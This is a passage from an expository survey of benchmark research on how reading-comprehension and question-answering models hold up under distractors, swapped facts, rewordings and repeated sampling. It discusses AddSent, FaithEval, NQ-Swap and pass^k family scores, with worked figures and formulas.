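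This procedure counts as an adversary, although it doesn't aim to mislead. The F1 scores of the 16 fine-tuned encoders tested fell only slightly, by between 0.2% and 1.0% of the original score on the first version of SQuAD, and by at most 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. The largest loss on answerable questions alone was 3.1%.

The purpose of an edit made little difference. Corrections and improvements could cause failures, and vandalism sometimes led a model to the right answer. The edit's location seemed to matter more. Among answerable questions, edits left the sentence containing the answer unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where every model stayed correct, but in only 34.5% of those where at least one model began to fail.

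Wu and colleagues also tested the same encoders on their own version of AddSent, which puts the distractor at the beginning of the passage. On the first version of SQuAD, the encoders lost between 12% and 26%, far more than they lost to real edits. The correlation between the two losses was only about 0.2 across the 16 encoders. This is weak evidence that the two are independent, because the losses from real edits were so small that chance may explain most of the differences between encoders. They also warn that human checkers found many of their AddSent examples invalid.

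For these encoders, then, the objection is largely right. A large loss under AddSent did not mean a large loss from everyday editing.

### A test set made from the failures

Wu and colleagues then built two harder test sets from the edits that had made encoders fail, and tried them on language models. They counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other. Falcon-7B had the worst result, losing 28% of its original score on the second set.

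These losses are much larger than the encoders' losses on randomly chosen edits, but they are inflated by the way the sets were made. The researchers dropped every question on which no encoder had failed. They also compared the older and newer versions of each passage and labelled as "original" whichever version made the edit look more damaging. DeBERTa-large lost 0.5% on the random edits to SQuAD's first version and 15% on the harder set built from the same source. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the selection.

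The selection didn't involve the language models, so their lower scores show that some edits that cause errors in encoders also cause errors in language models. We can't tell from these scores how often this happens, because GPT-4o answered a net 17 fewer of the 234 questions in the first set correctly, and SQuAD's development set has 10,570 questions.

Results on four other datasets better indicate performance on ordinary new text, because Wu and colleagues didn't select those edits for causing failures. Language models with up to 14 billion parameters lost 3% to 5% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and at most 2.4% on HotpotQA, where answers require combining several passages. On DROP and TyDi QA, the results ranged from a loss of 10% to a gain of 3%. An earlier version of the paper, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, reported much larger losses on DROP, so those figures may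 depend heavily on details of the method.

One of the harder examples shows that distractors can occur naturally. The passage lists business figures who attended the University of Chicago, and the question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO is among them. The answer is Jon Corzine. Another version of the passage has a longer list, which includes Jon Winkelried, a former chief *operating* officer of Goldman Sachs. With this version, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B both changed their answer from Corzine to Winkelried. The longer list resembles an AddSent distractor because it names a person of the right type, tied to the right company, in the wrong job, though its writer was presumably just adding alumni.

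Larger changes to a passage may also affect accuracy more than a single edit. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested eight small language models whose training data is public, so they could measure how much each passage differed from the version the model trained on. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the passage. One model with 7 billion parameters scored 71.1% on BoolQ when the passage was very close to its training version and 12.5% when it was very different. Human readers showed no consistent decline.

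A score of 12.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the researchers had kept only questions the model got wrong without the passage. On a yes/no question, a model that ignores the passage and repeats its earlier answer will be wrong again. The low score therefore suggests that the model often did this, not that the passages had become too hard to understand.

### Three kinds of accuracy

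The table gives three F1 scores that are easy to confuse. All three are for single BiDAF networks, but the AddSent score comes from Jia and Liang's copy of the network and their smaller set of questions.

| Score | Question it answers | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the same source | How well will the model do on more questions like those in the test? | 77.2 (SQuAD) |
| Average accuracy on a new source | How well will it do on this other kind of text? | 56.2 (Amazon reviews) |
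| Accuracy under chosen alterations | How well will it do when something has altered the text in a way that could mislead it? | 34.3 (AddSent) |

A shop that wants a model to answer questions from its customers' reviews needs to know the model's average accuracy on those reviews. The best way to measure this is to write questions about a sample of the reviews and test the model on them, and the AddSent score would be a poor substitute for that test.

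Accuracy under adversarial alterations matters more when the text comes from strangers who would benefit from a wrong answer. For example, a seller may want a model to name their product when asked about a competitor's. The seller can try different wordings until one works, much as AddSent does, and then use it on every page, so it no longer matters how rare such wording is in ordinary text.

Search results can cause a similar problem without anyone intending it. A search engine selects pages that resemble the question, so it will often return passages about the right event in the wrong year, or about a person with a similar name. The share r of passages with a distractor may be much higher than in an encyclopedia. A test with random distractors, like AddOneSent, is closer to this situation than one that searches for the worst case, because nobody has picked the passages most likely to mislead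 the model.

Even a model with high adversarial accuracy is only partly protected against strangers, because they don't have to keep their alterations valid. For example, if a seller's page falsely states that a product won an award, a model that repeats the claim has read the page correctly.

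## Language models: distractors and remembered answers

A language model trained on much of the web is less likely than a fine-tuned encoder to depend on the quirks of one dataset, but it may have memorized the answers to test questions. Its free-form answers are also harder to score.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, at first counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. On HotpotQA, this rule rejected 36 of 200 responses that were right. It can reject a response for saying "three" instead of "3". They switched to a second language model as judge, which still rejected 17 right answers among the 400 cases they checked by hand. F1 penalises long answers. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler found that Llama-2-13B produced more of the correct words when it reasoned step by step, but its F1 fell from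 50.8 to 47.9 because its answers were longer. A distractor that makes a model give a longer explanation could therefore lower its F1 even though its answer is still right.

### False chains of evidence

The evidence on language models comes from distractors newer than AddSent's. Distractors that only share words with the question may have little effect on these models. Bhuiya and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B with AddDoc, a 2019 method that adds such paragraphs to HotpotQA questions and had badly misled models fine-tuned on that dataset. Llama-2-70B scored 53.9 F1 without the added paragraphs and 54.6 with them.

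They then wrote distractors that imitate a whole line of reasoning. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. One real paragraph identifies the game as *Spy Hunter*, and another names Adam Dawes as the creator of a remake. The false paragraphs describe *Road Blaster*, a 1983 game by Atari, and its 2003 remake by Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields", although the question asks about a Bally Midway game.

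To make the false paragraphs, a program splits the question into two steps and changes a detail. GPT-4 then writes a paragraph for each step of the altered question, using invented names. These replace irrelevant paragraphs, so the input is no longer than before.

GPT-4's F1 score fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two false paragraphs. On other questions, it fell from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. GPT-3.5 lost 24 points on average. Longformer, an encoder for long texts that the researchers had fine-tuned on HotpotQA, lost 20.

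The encoder and the language models seem to have failed for different reasons. In one variant, all the false paragraphs imitated the question's second step. This added more text resembling the real answer sentence but left the false chain of reasoning incomplete. Longformer lost 24 points on this variant, slightly more than before, while GPT-3.5 lost only 16. This fits the idea that the encoder matched words, while the language models followed a chain of reasoning without checking every detail.

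The researchers created the distractors without using the models under test, except that GPT-4 wrote the paragraphs it later had to read. They inspected 232 examples by hand and discarded 13 that contradicted the real evidence. Five volunteers then answered 49 multiple-choice questions using only the key sentences. The volunteers averaged 70.6%, and pooling their votes gave 84.6%. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the distractors don't trouble people. But the volunteers never saw the questions without distractors, so the study can't show how much the distractors lowered their scores.

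### Distractors found by searching

In *Adaptive Distraction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) fitted each distractor to a particular model and reported an average performance drop of over 45%. The test uses multiple-choice questions without a passage, so the adversary adds text to the question itself. An earlier version of the paper, *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in detail.

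For each wrong option, a language model writes some text that makes the option more tempting. The model under attack then answers the altered question five times. If r is the share of right answers and d is the number of additions so far, the search gives the altered question the value

$$V = \frac{e^{2/r}}{d}$$

and continues from the question with the highest value. It therefore concentrates on alterations that have already made the model unreliable. If r reaches 0, the search has succeeded. An automatic check rejects additions that change the question's meaning, and the text may grow to at most ten times its original length.

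Huang and colleagues ran the search against GPT-4o-mini and then gave the altered questions to other models too. On exam questions from the MMLU collection, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 25.5%. GPT-4o, which they hadn't used in the search, fell from 87.0% to 55.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 87.7% to 64.5%. In a smaller comparison, seven models averaged 84.3% on the original questions and 77.4% when a language model wrote a distraction in a single attempt. After the search, they averaged 32.3%, so most of the drop came from searching.

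These figures are probably lower than adversarial accuracy would be. The search keeps only altered questions that the attacked model got wrong in all five tries, and in one check it found such alterations for 59% of randomly chosen questions. The test seems to leave out the other questions, which would partly explain the low scores.

Five students compared altered questions with the originals and judged that the answer still held for 91% to 99% of the altered questions, depending on the dataset, so invalid examples can't explain most of the drop. But the students didn't answer the altered questions themselves, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

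Some examples are still debatable. One question asks how drinking coffee affects your growth, and the correct option is that it doesn't. The added text mentions studies suggesting that too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density, "potentially impacting overall growth". A model that switches to the option that coffee stops you growing taller has followed the added text, which would count in its favour in a reading test.

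Telling the models to focus on the essential question changed their scores by less than three points. Training helped much more, raising the score of a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 19.5% to 68.0% on new questions altered by the same search. As with BiDAF and AddSent, this result doesn't show how well the model would handle distractors made in another way.

### Distractors written in advance

A distractor can also lower accuracy without any search. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added text to 2,766 examples from 11 datasets covering documents, mathematics, science, social bias and the use of tools. They presented each example alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard" distractor that a language model wrote after seeing only the question. The table shows scores on two datasets whose questions require combining several documents.

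| Model | MuSiQue, alone | Random document | Hard distractor | MultihopRAG, alone | Random document | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest scores without distractors, but hard distractors lowered its scores by about 50 points on each dataset. It lost fewer than five points on mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 lost 29 points on MultihopRAG to an irrelevant document and only 7 to a hard distractor, so a distractor that more closely resembles the question doesn't always do more harm.

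The paper's abstract reports drops of "up to 80%". That figure is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most influence. Hard distractors reduced the model's score on one tool-use test from 10.2 to 0.8, which helped lower its harmonic mean over all 11 datasets from 32.4 to 6.3. Its ordinary mean fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

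The main doubt about these results is their validity. A filter removed 2.7% of the data to ensure that no distractor helped solve the problem. A distractor that directly contradicts the correct answer could still pass, since it wouldn't help. The description of the filter includes no human check, so some of the drop on document questions may come from added text that actually supports a different answer.

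Lee, Jo and colleagues also gave models tools such as a calculator and a retriever, which fetches documents. The tools raised scores when there were no distractors but lowered them when there were. The researchers suggest that models with tools rely too heavily on whatever the tools return, and that early mistakes then carry into later steps.

### How many distractors it takes

Gao and colleagues varied the share of hard distractors in texts of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a novel. One passage in each text contains the answer. The hard distractors are Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question but that don't contain the answer. The rest of the text is filler or random passages.

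The first few hard distractors did most of the harm. Gao and colleagues calculated how much of the total loss had occurred once 10% of the distractors were hard. The figure would be 10% if every hard distractor did equal damage, but it was 58% for Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset. Most other combinations of model and dataset also showed a steep early drop.

They explain this by how a language model distributes its attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the next word. The weights sum to one, so passages compete for them. If a share p of the distractors is hard, the passage with the answer receives

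$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

Here a is the attention the distractors would attract if all were easy, divided by the attention the answer passage attracts. b is the same ratio if all were hard, and c covers the rest of the prompt. Suppose a is 1, b is 50 and c is 0. The answer passage gets 50% of the attention when no distractors are hard, 14% when a tenth are, and 2% when all are, so making the first tenth hard causes about three quarters of the loss.

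The formula describes attention rather than accuracy, so it predicts the shape of the decline better than its size. It also implies that removing half of the hard distractors helps very little. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in further experiments, where filtering helped mainly by shortening the text unless it removed nearly all the hard distractors.

The adversary didn't query the tested models. GPT-4o-mini checked that the distractors didn't contain the answer, while people checked only the marking. The longest texts had about a thousand passages, so the filter must have missed some that did contain the answer. These mistakes would mostly make the measured harm too small, because a distractor that contains the correct answer makes the question easier. Passages that support a different, equally defensible answer would make the measured harm too large.

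The newest models in these distractor tests date from 2025, so the scores are only weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Why a distractor can't expose a remembered answer

If a language model has memorised that John Elway was the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, it could answer the question correctly without using the passage. Adding the sentence about Jeff Dean and Champ Bowl XXXIV wouldn't affect its answer, so the model would appear to be an excellent reader.

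This holds for any alteration that changes only the passage and keeps the correct answer. If the model's answer depends on the question alone, then f(p, q) = f(p′, q) for every altered passage p′, so

$$v((p', q, a), f) = v((p, q, a), f) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Adv}(f) = \mathrm{Acc}(f)$$

The gap is exactly zero, however cleverly the adversary chooses its distractors.

An adversary that changes the answer can expose such a model. If it replaces "John Elway" with "Dan Marino" throughout the passage, the correct answer a′ is "Dan Marino", and a model that still answers "John Elway" scores 0. The table compares three imaginary models on this question.

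| How the model answers | Original | Jeff Dean sentence added | Elway replaced with Marino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the passage | right | right | right |
| Picks a name near words like the question's | right | wrong | right |
| Remembers the answer | right | right | wrong |

Replacing the name doesn't expose a model that only matches words, because the new name appears in the same place as the old one. A test of reading therefore needs both distractors and replaced names. A distractor was enough for BiDAF in 2017, because the model had learned only from SQuAD's training articles and could hardly have known the answers to questions about other articles.

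Remembered answers can make other tests ambiguous too. Bhuiya and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B HotpotQA questions without one of the two paragraphs needed to answer them. The model still scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on the original dataset. They attribute this to shortcuts in the remaining text, but a model that remembered some of the answers would produce the same result.

### Swapped names

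The best-known test of this kind is *NQ-Swap*, which Longpre and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses *Natural Questions*, a set of questions that people typed into Google, paired with Wikipedia passages. The researchers replaced the answer in each passage with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's, and treated the replacement as the correct answer.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on NQ-Swap and on the same questions with the original passages. The models averaged 76.0 F1 on the original passages and 56.9 on the swapped ones. A remembered answer counts as correct with the original passage and as wrong with the swapped one, so memory probably raises the first score and lowers the second, which makes both poor measures of reading.

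They also measured the effect of the instruction by telling each model either to answer from the passage or to ignore it and use its own knowledge. Switching between these instructions changed the log-odds of the passage's answer over the memorised one by between 1.4 and 8.4, depending on the model. A change of 1.4 multiplies the odds by about 4, and a change of 8.4 multiplies them by more than 4,000. Replacing the passage with an unrelated one typically changed the log-odds about seven times as much.

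Lee, Park and Lim used this to make models follow the passage more closely without retraining them. Their method compares the probability the model gives each possible next word with the probability it would give if the instruction were reversed or the passage replaced, and favours words that the real prompt makes more likely. This raised the NQ-Swap score to 64.9 and slightly improved scores on ordinary passages. An older method, which compares the full prompt with the question alone, also raised scores on passages that contradict known facts but lowered them by two points on ordinary passages.

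Part of the drop on NQ-Swap may come from clumsy swaps. If the passage still describes Elway's career after his name is replaced, the details no longer fit the new name, and a model may discount the passage. *ParamMute* (2025) reports that studies that swap names find that models rely too much on memory, while other studies find that models rely too much on false passages, even ones invented by a language model.

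### FaithEval

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) used invented passages to test whether models follow the text they are given. For the counterfactual part of the benchmark, they took about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science tests and had a language model write several paragraphs of false evidence for a wrong option in each. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The passage claims that wood is magnetic, so the answer counted as correct is "Wood is magnetic" instead of "Wood is buoyant".

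GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without any passage. With the false passages, it chose the option the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample, so the passages were clear enough. The instruction also told the models to use "only the information provided in the context".

Larger models weren't consistently better at this. Lee, Park and Lim's six small models averaged 63.6% on the same test, well above GPT-4o, though with a somewhat different instruction. A model that doesn't know why wood floats has no remembered answer to override, so a lower score can reflect more knowledge instead of worse reading. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, likewise warn that methods for making models more factually accurate can make them less faithful to the text.

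A high score is also ambiguous, because matching words may be enough to get one. Ming and colleagues accepted a passage only if it contained every word of the false answer, and tried to make sure it supported no other option. A program that chose the option whose words appear in the passage would probably do well.

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on 365 examples to prefer answers that copy long stretches of the passage. The model then scored 92.8% on FaithEval's counterfactual questions, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. The training data included 241 FaithEval questions, which the researchers removed from the test, so the model had trained on passages in the same style. It also did well on *ConFiQA*, another set of passages with false facts, which suggests that it had learned to rely on passages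 more generally, though this is a different skill from identifying which sentence answers the question.

FaithEval has two other parts that change the correct answer. In one, a language model removes the evidence from the passage, so the correct response becomes "unknown". All 18 models scored lower on these passages than on the originals, by 13.6 to 68.4 points. Phi-3-medium scored 75.8% on the originals and 7.4% on the edited passages. It may have remembered the answers or guessed, and we can't tell which from the score.

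In the other part, two passages give different answers and the correct response is "conflict". The GPT-4 models averaged about 89% and the Phi-3 models about 6%. However, adding the instruction to answer "conflict" when passages disagree lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on consistent passages from 90% to 85%.

### A smaller effect, and the choice of judge

The conflict between memory and text seems much weaker when the task is to restate given facts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine models short lists of facts about local Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to write the facts out as sentences. Some lists were true, some had real names and dates swapped around, and some used invented names. Another language model rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each text followed its list.

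With Kimi K3 as the judge, texts based on swapped facts scored an average of 0.049 points lower than texts based on true facts. With DeepSeek V4 Pro judging the same texts, the gap was 0.177 points, more than three times as large. On a separate sample of 108 texts, agreement with human ratings was 0.71 for Kimi and 0.35 for DeepSeek, where 0 is chance. Using only DeepSeek would have made the conflict look much stronger.

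Even the small effect Kimi measured may be an artefact of its scoring. Its ratings were higher than human ratings by 0.35 points on true facts but by only 0.16 on swapped ones. That difference of 0.19 is larger than the effect itself, so the models may have been just as faithful to false facts as to true ones.

Some errors clearly came from memory. One list gave the date of the Battle of White Mountain as 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date. But such cases were too rare to affect the averages much, and telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative made almost no difference.

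The small models recognised which lists were true barely more often than chance, so they often had nothing in memory that could conflict with the text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the large models also lost almost nothing on lists they had classified as false. The task may matter more, since a question such as "Who was the quarterback?" prompts a model to recall the answer, whereas an instruction to write out a list of facts doesn't. These results are consistent with the larger gap on NQ-Swap, but they are a reason not to generalise it to every use of a text.

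### When the passage is wrong

Changing the answer creates a validity problem, because people may disagree about whether the new answer is correct. Distractors mostly avoid this problem. If the passage claims that wood floats because it is magnetic and the question asks why wood floats, one careful reader may repeat the claim and another may answer that the passage is wrong, even though both understood it.

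The disagreement has practical consequences in medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues built a set of medical questions with counterfactual evidence from clinical trials. They point out that faithfulness to the supplied text is usually desirable there, but ask what a model should do when the text conflicts with what it has learned or with safety rules. A doctor who wants a summary of a trial needs its result, even if it is surprising, but a patient who asks which treatment works could come to harm if the model repeats false evidence.

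The instruction can determine which answer is correct. If the model is told to give the passage's reason, "Wood is magnetic" is right and an answer that corrects the science is wrong. A low score still doesn't prove the model misread the passage, because it may have understood the passage and disregarded the instruction. Asking the model both what reason the passage gives and whether that reason is true would help distinguish misreading from disregarding the instruction.

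An adversary can also avoid the contradiction by inventing the names in both the passage and the question. If an imaginary quarterback holds the age record in an imaginary championship, a model can't have memorized the answer, and the passage contradicts no known fact. This tests whether a model can answer from the text when it has no alternative. Testing whether it would still use the text when it has a remembered answer requires a passage that contradicts that answer.

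## Models that answer differently each time

Jia and Liang's formula assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same passage and question, as the networks of 2017 did. A language model usually picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it calculates, so it may answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Researchers can turn this sampling off and always take the most probable word, but in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), repeated runs without sampling still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

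### Two faults, one score

Two hypothetical models take a test that has four wordings of every question. The erratic model has a 10% chance of answering wrongly each time it is asked a question, whatever the wording. The brittle model always gives the same answer to the same wording, but on 40% of the questions it gets one of the four wordings wrong.

| What has to be right | Erratic model | Brittle model |
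|---|---|---|
| One run of one wording | 90% | 90% |
| One run of each of the four wordings | 66% | 60% |
| Four runs of one wording | 66% | 90% |
| Four runs of each of the four wordings | 19% | 60% |

The two models get similar scores, 66% and 60%, when an adversary tries each wording once and keeps any failure. Repeating a single wording shows how different they are.

The erratic model's 66% is also misleading, because its accuracy is 90% on every wording. Adversarial accuracy is supposed to be an upper bound on accuracy in the worst case, but with sampled answers it can be lower. If v₁ to v<sub>m</sub> are the scores on one run of each of m wordings, and E stands for the average over many repetitions, then

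$$E[\min(v_1, \ldots, v_m)] \le \min(E[v_1], \ldots, E[v_m])$$

The left side is the score when the adversary keeps the worst of m single runs. The right side is the model's accuracy on the wording it handles worst. Running the model again on the wording the adversary chose, and scoring only the new answer, restores the bound, at least on average. The erratic model would then score 90% and the brittle one 60%.

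### pass@1, pass^k and families

Researchers now have standard names for these scores. For a given prompt (the text and any image that the model receives), pass@1 is the chance that a single run is right, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If a model is right on c of n runs, the estimates for the first and last of these are

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

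The formula for pass^k takes all possible selections of k runs and gives the share that contain no mistake. With six runs and k = 4, there are 15 selections. A model that is right in all six runs scores 100%, one right in five scores 5/15, or 33%, and one right in four scores 1/15, or 7%.

A family is a question together with its variants. Family pass^k is the chance that all k runs are right on every one of the m versions:

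$$\text{family pass}^k = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \text{pass}^k_j$$

Family pass^k extends adversarial accuracy to models whose answers vary. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, family pass^k is 1 when the model is right on every version and 0 otherwise, for any k. Its average over all families is then the adversarial accuracy against a worst-case adversary whose candidates include the original. If the model's answers vary, it must be more reliable on each version to score well at a larger k. With four versions and k = 4, the model has to be right four times on each version, or 16 times out of 16.

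### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) used these scores to test 18 models on 544 prompts. They wrote 136 easy "seed" questions and three variants of each, then ran every model six times on every prompt. The tasks include counting objects, sorting lists and following instructions about format. None of the 20 categories tests reading comprehension the way SQuAD does, and 79 of the 136 question families (a seed and its variants) use images.

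The researchers might make a variant by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the picture, keeping the type of task and its difficulty the same, though the right answer may change. In one family, the pictures show words in coloured letters, and one version asks for the colour of the second letter of each word while another asks for the colours of all the vowels. Such variants still fit Jia and Liang's definition of an adversary, but they differ from the original more than a paraphrase would.

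The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs. They applied the same rule to the variants, using seven models. They then removed families whose seed fewer than three of four people had solved, along with any that had ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys. From each remaining family they dropped one variant, usually the easiest for models unless the checks had flagged another.

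Because of this selection, the scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. The effect is milder than in a test set made of one model's failures. A single error in 20 runs was enough to keep a seed, so a question that all five models got right 99% of the time would have had an 18% chance of being kept. 16 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested also came out after they had finished collecting prompts, though the prompts may still be unusually hard for models that resemble the earlier ones.

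People answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly without calculators or other tools. Their score was 80.3% before the researchers removed the seeds that people found hardest. Each person answered a seed once and nobody answered the variants, so there is no human score for 16 right answers in a row. If people made mistakes independently on 9.2% of questions, they would pass only about 21% of families, for the same reason that taking the worst of five results lowered human scores in 2017.

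The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single runs. When all 16 runs had to be right, they passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five got at least one of the 16 runs right in almost every family, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

The 57 text-only families are more relevant to reading. The nine best models passed 83% to 97% of them, compared with 64% to 89% of the families with images. GPT-6.2 Astra passed about 97% of the text-only families, failing only about two.

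A refusal also counts as a failure, and the strict score magnifies its effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. That drop doesn't measure how well the model handles changes in wording.

### Where the errors fall

One way to separate random slips from failures on particular prompts is to calculate what the family score would be if the errors were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the model would pass a family with probability

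$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$$

GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of families, so its errors must cluster. They could cluster on single prompts or on whole families that the model finds hard. A different baseline helps distinguish the two. It uses pass^4, the chance of answering one prompt correctly four times, and assumes independence only between the four prompts in a family. The model's pass^4 is 97.5%, which gives a baseline of 0.975⁴, or about 90%. The table shows both baselines for several models.

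| Model | Single run | Family score if all runs were independent | Family score if only prompts were independent | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 14% | 25.6% |

For the three stronger models, the second baseline is close to the actual score. Their errors therefore mostly fall on one prompt per family, and failing one prompt does little to predict whether the model will fail the others in that family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of families with any error had errors on exactly one of the four prompts.

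GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the brittle model in the toy example. Its chance of at least one right answer in four runs is 97.9%, barely higher than its chance of four right answers. It therefore got about 11 of the 544 prompts wrong nearly every time and almost always got the rest right.

When the same model did less reasoning before answering, its answers became less consistent. Its single-run accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its family score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. The chance of at least one right answer in four runs stayed at 97.9%, so most of the new errors were on prompts it could still answer.

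Most models got some prompts wrong on all six runs and others wrong on only some runs. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in the family score to each kind of prompt, on average across models.

A model that steadily fails one prompt isn't necessarily reacting to its wording, since each variant may also come with a new picture. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 wrong runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. That variant may expose a weakness that the models share, or it may be harder. The answer key could also be wrong, although this family had passed a manual check. When the researchers had another language model review the wrong answers, it judged 3% of them possibly right. Even a few mistakes in the answer key would matter for a model that steadily fails only 11 prompts.

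### Which errors suggest a shortcut

A model that relies on a shortcut should fail on all or most runs when the cue points to the wrong answer. Consistent failure on one version and success on the others therefore suggests a shortcut. Errors that are equally likely on every version are not evidence of one, however much they lower a worst-case score.

But steady failures have other causes too. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects that overlap. The clearest sign of a shortcut is that in 8% of wrong runs, the model answered a familiar version of the question. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. This is overstability, and it probably also involves a remembered answer. The 8% is approximate, because a language model assigned the causes after reading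 one wrong answer for each prompt and model. A second language model chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

Some errors that look random could also come from shortcuts. Suppose a distractor lowers a model's success rate on a question from 100% to 70%. Over six runs the model would usually get some right and some wrong, so the question would count towards the random half of the shortfall even though the distractor caused every error. Comparing success rates with and without the distractor would reveal this, but six runs aren't enough for a single question, because a model with a true success rate of 70% gets all six right 12% of the time.

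### Rewording compared with rerunning

Comparing two answers to the same wording with two answers to different wordings gives a more direct measure. Let s₁ and s₂ be a model's success rates on two wordings of a question. If both answers are to wording 1, the chance that exactly one is right is 2s₁(1 − s₁), and likewise for wording 2. If there is one answer to each wording, the chance is s₁(1 − s₂) + s₂(1 − s₁). Subtracting the average of the two same-wording chances from this leaves

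$$(s_1 - s_2)^2$$

The extra disagreement between wordings is therefore 0 if the success rates are equal, and 1 if the model is always right on one wording and always wrong on the other.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* reports more disagreement between different wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's correctness differed between two runs of the same wording 6.6% of the time and between two wordings 17.2% of the time. The difference of 10.6 points would arise if about one pair of wordings in nine reversed the result completely and the rest had no effect. Repeating a single prompt therefore makes a model look more reliable than it will be for people who phrase the question in their own way.

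*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) covers a task closer to reading comprehension, answering questions with the help of retrieved text. Accuracy fell much more when people rewrote the questions than it varied across three sampled runs, so the drop is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But the comparison uses overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how often rerunning a question changes the answer.

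### The worst of several rewordings

Faghih and colleagues found that rewording questions hardly changed average accuracy, but they also counted how often a model was right on every wording. With sampling off, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly and averaged 73.7% over all the wordings. It got every wording right for only 58.5% of the questions and at least one wording right for 85.7%, so for about 27% of the questions its success depended on the wording. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy fell from 38.3% to 25.0% when every wording had to be right.

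Those rewordings were not meant to cause errors, but in *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write rewordings that do. The model earned a higher reward when its rewording kept the question's meaning but led another model to a wrong answer. The table shows the share of GPT-5's originally correct answers that became wrong, and the share that five independent tries would have produced.

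| Dataset | One rewording | Worst of five | Worst of five if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |
| PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% | 35% |
| TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% | 27% |

The worst-of-five losses are well below the figures for independent failures, so the failures cluster on certain questions. GPT-5's answers were probably stable on most questions and unstable on a few, where almost any awkward wording could change them.

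Yu and colleagues also switched sampling off in the models they tested, so most of these losses presumably come from the wording. With sampling on, starting from questions the model had answered correctly would itself create losses. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, that question enters the comparison half the time, and the model then fails it half the time on the next run even if nobody changes a word.

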